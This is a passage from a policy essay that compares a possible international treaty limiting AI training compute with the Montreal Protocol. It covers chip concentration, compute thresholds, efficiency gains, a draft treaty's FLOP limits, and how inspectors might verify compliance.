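AI computing power is roughly twice as concentrated by country as CFC production was, even counting the European Community as one country. The estimates cover only clusters that outsiders have identified, so they may understate China's share, and they record where the machines are, not who rents them. Computing power looks less concentrated when measured by number of locations instead of performance. Gomes also cites a 2024 study that found 101 cloud-computing regions offering AI chips, 49 in the United States and China and 52 elsewhere. Many countries have some AI chips, but few have enough in one place to train a frontier model.

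Even under the ozone treaty, high concentration did not guarantee an easy phase-out. The same US regulations list only two American producers of methyl bromide, a pesticide whose phase-out slipped by years. Great Lakes Chemical had 71 per cent of 1991 output and Ethyl Corporation 29 per cent, which gives a concentration index of about 5,900, well above the figure for CFCs. The resistance came from the farmers who used the pesticide. AI also has an enormous number of users, who could resist in the same way however few companies train the models.

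### Few because entry is hard, or few for other reasons

The number of producers at one moment is a poor guide to how many there could be. CFCs could have had many producers. *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement* (Ferguson, Muir and Young, 1990) explains that simple chemical reactions were enough to make them cheaply and in bulk. The industry was small for commercial reasons. DuPont's scale let it undercut rivals, and CFCs cost so much to ship relative to their price that producers built their plants near the big markets. Any government with a chemical industry could have had a CFC plant if it wanted one badly enough.

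CFC production was already spreading. The American share of world output fell from over 70 per cent in the early 1960s to 34 per cent in 1984. According to McDonald's figures, output of the two main CFCs grew by less than 2 per cent in both Europe and the United States between 1986 and 1987, but by 36 per cent among reporting companies elsewhere. Formosa Plastics, a Taiwanese company, planned to start production in 1989. The small number of producers gave the treaty's drafters an opening in 1987, but they had to act to keep it. They discouraged members from giving non-parties the technology, loans or subsidies to build CFC plants, and they restricted trade so that a new producer outside the treaty would have fewer customers.

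Advanced chips, by contrast, are extremely hard to start producing. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to turn EUV lithography into a product, and a company that obtained the machines would still have to learn to run a fabrication plant at high yield. A new producer could not enter quickly, however much it spent. The small number of chip producers is therefore more durable than the small number of CFC makers was, and it does not depend on a treaty.

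Training a frontier model is expensive, mostly because of the compute, but knowledge of how to do it spreads through papers, departing staff and published weights. OpenAI took the lead in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, when it released its first in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American restrictions on chip exports, published the weights of a comparable model for anyone to download.

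### How long a lead in models lasts

The gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly short, around seven months by an estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty described earlier, contains a similar guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

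These numbers are roughly how long an agreement could work while leaving someone out. An agreement among American companies alone would need to include China in well under a year. One between the United States and China would have perhaps two years to bring in or restrain the rest. The ozone treaty took twenty-two years to become universal and still worked, because each tonne of CFCs did a small share of the damage, so controlling two-thirds of consumption controlled about two-thirds of the problem. Some harms from AI also add up this way, but a single developer outside the agreement could cause all of the harm from an uncontrollable superintelligence by creating one. Covering 90 per cent of the world's computing power would help only if the remaining 10 per cent were too scattered or too weak to create it.

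A constant lag also means that the leaders never keep any particular ability to themselves for long. Perhaps three companies have the best models at any given time, but the number that can match what those companies had two years earlier keeps growing. For older abilities, counting producers soon stops making sense because the weights are public. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than two million public models by 2025. This figure shows how many people can alter a model after its release, but not how many organisations could train a frontier model, since most of the models are small and a great many are modified copies of somebody else's work. The Qwen3.5 models, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in February 2026, came with compressed versions that run on ordinary computers.

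The use of Chinese open-weight models has spread to large American companies. "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that start-ups and big firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. They regard this as a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to keep them out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had reason to stress the danger, but their account of why companies choose these models is believable because low prices and good performance are common reasons to choose a product.

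Airbnb, which uses a Chinese developer's published model, resembles a refrigerator maker that bought CFCs, except that a company with a model's weights can copy them as often as it likes. Those copies would still work if the developer later stopped publishing or joined a treaty. An agreement among frontier developers could therefore control only future models, and only if it took effect before their weights were public.

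### Chips as the counterpart to CFCs

For these reasons, advocates of a limit on compute usually think that chips resemble CFCs more closely than models do. Baxter stressed that chips are expensive and scarce. The superintelligence draft treaty also relies on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of AI chips, which governments could track from the factory. McDonald explains that governments regulated the few places where CFCs were made because they could not watch every spray can. Chip factories would be the equivalent point of control for AI. Limiting data centres would work less well, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which suggests that a newcomer who already had the chips could soon house them.

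The comparison with CFCs has limits. CFC users needed fresh supplies every year, so cuts in production soon affected them. Chips work for years, so a government that stopped all production tomorrow would still have to deal with the millions already installed. Unlike the CFC producers, chipmakers also have no obvious replacement to sell.

Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is not a member of the United Nations and cannot join most treaties. The Montreal Protocol partly addressed this problem by exempting non-parties from its trade restrictions if they complied with its main provisions. In 1987 Taiwan took eight CFCs off the list of substances its industries were encouraged to make. Taiwan was a minor case then and would be the most important one in a chip treaty, but the same kind of exemption might well work.

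Smuggling is a more practical worry. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the draft treaty's figure of about $500,000 for 16 such chips, the network handled roughly 5,000. If they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. That is the most that either the draft treaty or the MAGIC plan would allow for one training run. A run a hundred times larger, closer to the scale of recent frontier models, would take them a year and a half. Smuggling on this scale does little to help others catch up with the leading developers, but it would be a serious problem for a treaty with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have to account for nearly every large batch of chips.

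China's own industry is the strongest reason to doubt that chips will stay scarce. Its leading fabricator, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes its best chips on older machines by repeating steps, which takes longer and leaves fewer usable chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Output has probably risen since. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

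Critics of chip controls say the controls themselves cause this. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative mostly move activity somewhere harder to see, and cites earlier research finding that restricting one part of the supply chain puts pressure on the others and pushes buyers towards larger numbers of weaker chips. The critics are surely partly right, since a Chinese AI company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little reason to settle for Huawei's. But the controls cannot be the whole cause, because China set out to make its own advanced chips well before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022. Nobody can say how much later the prototype would have come without them.

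The criticism also applies better to one country denying chips to another than to a treaty that both have joined. If China could keep buying chips as long as inspectors knew where they were, it would have less need for a separate supply chain. If China does build one, the world would have two sources of advanced chips, still fewer than the number of countries that made CFCs. But the United States and its allies would lose bargaining power. At present, if China refused to sign, they could slow it by withholding chips and the machines that make them. Once China can supply itself, probably around 2030, no limit on chips would work without its consent.

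## Defining what would be controlled

Governments that agree to limit something must be able to tell whether a particular shipment, machine or piece of software counts. This was easy for ozone-depleting chemicals, because laboratories can identify and weigh them.

### How the ozone treaty counts chemicals

UNEP's *Annex A* lists the eight chemicals covered by the 1987 protocol in two groups and gives each chemical a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential. This is the amount of ozone that a tonne of the chemical destroys, divided by the amount that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The halons have higher weights, at 3.0 for halon-1211, 6.0 for halon-2402 and 10.0 for halon-1301.

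Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year, imports 200 and exports 300. It makes no CFC-113 but imports 500 tonnes. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so its total is

CFC-11: (1,000 + 200 − 300) × 1.0 = 900
CFC-113: (0 + 500 − 0) × 0.8 = 400
Total: 1,300 weighted tonnes

If this was the country's consumption in 1986, the original treaty's 50 per cent cut would reduce it to 650. The country could keep all of its CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, and reduce its CFC-11 from 900 tonnes to 250. The negotiators therefore didn't have to decide which uses of CFCs mattered most. But no country could offset halons with cuts in CFCs, because the treaty limits each group separately.

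The negotiators also chose to count only chemicals in bulk, leaving out those already inside a refrigerator or other finished product. From 1993, exporting countries could no longer subtract sales to non-parties from their own consumption.

The weights did not have to be exact. A note in the annex calls them estimates that the parties will review and revise. Later scientific assessments put halon-1301's weight nearer 15 than the listed 10, but the parties did not change it, and the phase-out went ahead.

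### What an AI treaty could list

An AI treaty could define what it controls by training compute, chip performance, what a model can do in tests, or forbidden uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Legislators and regulators have already used the first two.

| Law | Where the line is | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights |
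| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later rounds of training | Developers publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers have similar duties and must report safety incidents within 72 hours |
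| US export rules of October 2023 | Chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, and some weaker but densely built ones | Sellers need a licence to export to China and certain other countries |

The US government has also dropped two thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first was in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The second was in a rule on exports of chips and model weights, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May.

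None of the three AI laws bans models that exceed its compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the EU's regulated category covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in that category, and its developer can try to prove otherwise.

The export rules, which rate chips by total processing performance, come closest to the ozone annex. This measure is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Its H20 scores about 2,400, or 0.15 of an H100. A treaty could add up a country's chips in H100-equivalents, as the ozone treaty adds up weighted tonnes.

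Companies can also design products to avoid a precise limit. Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers to fall below the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on it anyway. Officials can change the rules for products that meet a definition without changing the definition itself. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, which include the H100.

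Definitions based on capability, such as the one Schwab wants, leave much more to judgement. For example, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when the company's AI is advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In late 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside an outside investigation of the company and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, which carried out the investigation, but was not involved in it. Since the developer and an informed outsider can disagree about whether the threshold has been met, rival governments will too.

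### A draft treaty with a ban in FLOP

The most detailed attempt to put a compute limit into treaty language is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. Its main rules are:

- No one may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
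- A run below 10²² FLOP needs neither.
- No one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored facility.
- States prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

People could keep using today's models, and developers could still build systems for particular jobs, such as driving a car. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and governments could change the thresholds later. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They expect the halt to last perhaps decades, until researchers have a track record of several years solving problems in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

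The limit on chips supports the limit on training. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 18 days to perform 10²². The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

The ban itself is strict. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no one could legally train either of them again. Nor could anyone train a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Using the approximation from earlier, it would need

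6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nine times the draft's limit, but still under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C ÷ gᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of g = 3 from research published in 2024. At that rate, the example model, which needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now, would need 3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴ in two years. A developer could then, with approval, legally train an equally capable model under the unchanged treaty.

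A rate of 3 may be too low. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10, after counting every stage of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. For the example model, the different rates give these results:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.2 years | 9.8 years |
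| 3-fold | 2.0 years | 6.2 years |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 3.0 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The last column is more worrying, because a run of 10²² FLOP would need no approval at all.

All the published estimates that Epoch AI reviews cover a period when training runs were also growing every year, so the gains in efficiency may be hard to separate from the growth in scale. One experiment it describes compared a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says that innovations commonly help small runs little and large runs much more. If so, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency, and its cap would last longer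 than the table suggests. However, the evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, could make a cap go out of date faster. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. The draft treaty leaves today's large models in use, so developers would have plenty to distil. The draft would restrict monitored training runs to approved methods, so inspectors could forbid distillation in those runs, but they would not see smaller ones.

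### A filter or a ceiling

Heim and Koessler make a good case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate the compute before a training run begins, and can't easily reduce it without getting a worse model. A cloud-computing company can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler put the price of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

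They also admit that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more danger, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want regulators to use a compute threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Tests of the model would then largely determine what its developer had to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. If the government requires registration above a badly set threshold, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

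Hooker (2024) is much more critical. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker led a research group at Cohere, an AI company that such rules might affect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on the essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

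Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for, and they are probably right about a threshold used as a filter. But a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would use the threshold as a ceiling, which their defence does not cover. They argue that a cruder measure should carry lighter duties, and a ban is the heaviest duty. An error in the ceiling would either forbid a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. In 2024 they already classed models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as below the frontier, and they warned that a threshold that low was the most likely to catch harmless models, although it left a wide margin of safety.

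Events since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's case. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the first stage of training, because they expected later stages to add a limited amount. Developers soon began using much more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. After pretraining, the two predicted text about equally well, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

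A regulator can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California does. The compute used to run a finished model is a harder problem. A reasoning model often gives better answers if it works for longer, so someone can get more out of a model that is under the limit by paying to run it more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold covering this would depend on how each customer uses the model, which its developer cannot know in advance. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual running compute would probably waste most of it until researchers found ways to use it. The draft treaty does not cap the compute used to run models, partly because Scher and colleagues think that would require much more intrusive controls. They want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run.

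Another complaint about fixed thresholds, that regulators can have reasons both to raise and to lower them, applies less to a ban. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators who must examine every such model might want to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A ban would prevent most of those models from existing, so its administrators would mainly have reasons to lower the threshold.

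### Measuring how well a model predicts

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models by a different measure, pretraining loss, and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is the average of −ln(p) over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At three quarters, the loss would be 0.29. Developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

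A limit on loss would solve part of the efficiency problem, because an algorithm that lowers a model's loss brings it closer to the limit however little compute it uses. But such a limit could miss large gains in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports OpenAI figures that show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped very little of what OpenAI released before 2026, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

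Then the loss began to fall about seven times as fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*), thinks that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once. This is quite plausible, and it would mean that the new rate might not last. But whatever the cause, treaty negotiators who had used the trend up to 2025 to plan how their limits should change would have been badly wrong within a few months.

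Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, developers held back by a limit on loss would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI, for example, measured its models on its own private code. An international limit would need a common test text that developers had never seen, because they could otherwise train their models on it.

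### The ozone list changed too

A defender of compute limits can fairly reply that the ozone treaty's first list also needed revision. In 1990 the parties added ten more CFCs and two solvents, and they later added HCFCs, methyl bromide and HFCs. For HFCs, they adopted a second weight based on how much each one warms the climate. *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) lists both weights for the original CFCs. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 for ozone depletion and 4,750 for warming over a century, on a scale where carbon dioxide is 1. AI negotiators could also plan for revision. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and California requires an annual official review of its definitions.

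The ozone parties' revisions to their list show that a treaty doesn't need a perfect definition from the start, but they don't answer the objection about efficiency. The parties revised the list because they learned more or wanted to control more chemicals, and the old entries stayed valid. A molecule of CFC-12 released today does about the same damage as one released in 1987, because its structure determines how long it lasts and how much chlorine it carries. But the danger from a FLOP depends on the algorithm and data that a developer combines it with, and thousands of people are paid to improve both.

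Halving the CFC-113 needed to clean circuit boards therefore reduced both the weighted tonnes and the damage, but halving the compute needed to train a given model lowers the FLOP count without reducing the danger. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to look for such methods. They would look anyway because compute is expensive, but a ban would make success much more valuable.

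Revisions could keep a cap up to date only if they were frequent. The parties to the ozone treaty review its controls at least every four years. If efficiency tripled every year, a run at the limit would after four years be equivalent to one 81 times as large at the start. With a tenfold yearly gain, the figure would be 10,000. Governments could write an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty, but they would have to choose a factor to divide the cap by, and plausible factors range from 2 to 50. The reductions also could not continue for long, because dividing the draft's limit of 16 chips by three each year would bring it below a single H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues foresee that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

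This is why their draft restricts research as well as computing. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it necessary because progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and a completely different approach to AI might need far less. They hope to keep the restriction narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

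Restricting research makes sense if the aim is to hold capabilities still for decades, but it loses much of the clarity of a FLOP count. Research has no unit of measurement, and the line between forbidden and permitted work would be hard to draw. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent gains in efficiency may have come from better data, not new algorithms. In that case, the restriction would have to cover cleaning and selecting training data, which is routine work at any company that builds AI, including the narrow kinds that the draft allows. Officials would have to judge what each dataset was for, which is much harder than determining whether a cylinder contains CFC-12.

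## What inspectors could measure

Governments are unlikely to accept even a well-defined limit unless they can check whether others are keeping to it. Under the ozone treaty, the parties submit yearly reports, and scientists independently measure the chemicals in the air at remote stations around the world. In the 2010s, the measurements stopped matching the reports.

### The CFC-11 episode

The parties had agreed to end production of CFCs by 2010, and they had reported making almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Old products, mostly insulating foam, went on leaking it. Chemists can estimate the size of such a leak from the air alone. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so if all emissions stopped, the amount in the air would fall by about 1.7 per cent a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions must have made up the difference. The air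 held roughly 6 million tonnes at the time, which gives

6,000,000 × (0.0174 − 0.0085) ≈ 53,000 tonnes a year

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues used a fuller model and estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year. They also found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

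Before attributing the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions to illicit production, researchers had to rule out other explanations. Leakage from old products could explain the increase only if its rate had doubled over 15 years, which seemed improbable. If demolished buildings were the source, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions were falling. Changes in the circulation of the upper air might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

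Other evidence pointed to a new source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half, as new northern emissions would cause, because air mixes slowly across the equator. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 now tended to be rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

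Campaigners then went to China and found that foam manufacturers were widely using illegal CFC-11. In 2019 a study led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. China's environment ministry disputed this but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Global emissions fell by 26 per cent in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to NOAA (2021). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that eastern China's share had returned to its pre-2013 level. CIRES, a research institute in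 Colorado, calls the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

The reports alone would have missed the new CFC-11, since whoever made it reported nothing. Air measurements revealed it, but only about five years after production began. They traced part of the increase to two provinces but could not identify individual workshops. Scientists never traced a large part of the increase to any region, partly because much of the world has no station nearby. The extra CFC-11 was too little to delay the ozone layer's recovery by much, so slow, imprecise monitoring was good enough for the treaty.

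### Chips, buildings, power and cooling

AI developers emit nothing comparable to ozone-depleting gases, but they need chips, buildings, electricity and cooling in enormous quantities. Outsiders know the number of chips only roughly. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often keep exact sales secret, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). China's total is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

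Large buildings are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers combine commercial satellite images with building permits and company statements. From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it usually has rows of cooling fans outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

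IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. In June 2026, Epoch AI had three sources for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. A company filing suggested about 830 MW, the cooling equipment suggested 850 MW, and the gas turbines suggested 900 MW.

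Epoch AI now lists these as the five largest AI data centres. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), is a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia.

| Data centre | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
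| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 |

In early November 2026, New Carlisle was still the largest AI data center by power capacity, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

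The last column shows why power alone is a poor measure of computing. Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity as those in Colossus 2 for the same performance, so an inspector who measured power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could badly misjudge a site's computing capacity. The power estimates can also be wrong. About 80 per cent should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but Epoch AI's researchers once put the Wisconsin site at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

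Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent, which is impressive for a non-profit with no right to inspect anything. But most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where companies announce their plans, local governments publish permits, and hardly anyone was trying to hide. A government building a secret data centre would not publicise its plans. Some designs are also hard to recognise from above. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

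### Turning the traces into an inspection system

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out how inspectors could combine such evidence. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A full check would go roughly like this:

1. Owners and users of large clusters declare where their chips are and which models, data and code they run.
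2. Inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, to find out whether any have gone to undeclared sites.
3. Devices in each declared data centre measure power use or network traffic, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the computing.
4. Inspectors repeat random stretches of a declared training run on separate chips to see whether they get the same results.
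5. They test whether the declared models, data and code comply with the rules.

Developers would not hand their weights to a rival government, so the separate chips would sit in a cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the machines and make sure nobody had tampered with them. The inspected side would control what information left the building, which might be only a pass or fail result.

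A cheater needs to get past only one of these steps. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse of a declared site but only a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, a rational cheater would hide a site, and the whole system would have only a 50 per cent chance of catching them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover every step.

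| Layer | How it would work | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a signed record of the code and data they run | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Devices outside the chips estimate how much computing they did | Technical problems remain, and inspectors might need millions of sensors |
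| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Usable at short notice |
| Interviews | Staff answer questions within an agreed scope | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations with or without cooperation | Already in use, but other countries may not trust the findings |

If three independent layers of verification each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. Real layers would do worse because they are not fully independent. For example, a government that can keep its engineers from reporting a violation can probably also coach them for interviews.

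The layers that rely on people are the most ready to use, and the CFC-11 episode supports using them because investigators on the ground found what the air samples could not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. However, a secret project could manage with fewer people, and the number needed will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

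The technical layers would give firmer evidence, but governments would have to pay to develop them. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have already built or announced chips that can run a program on confidential data and certify the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests without either side exposing its secrets. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and engineers often cannot fix such flaws once a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices that technicians could attach to existing chips.

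*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion from harsher assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs monitoring devices inside data centres and a shared data centre that all sides have checked. Even then, detailed rules on AI in weapons would remain hard to verify.

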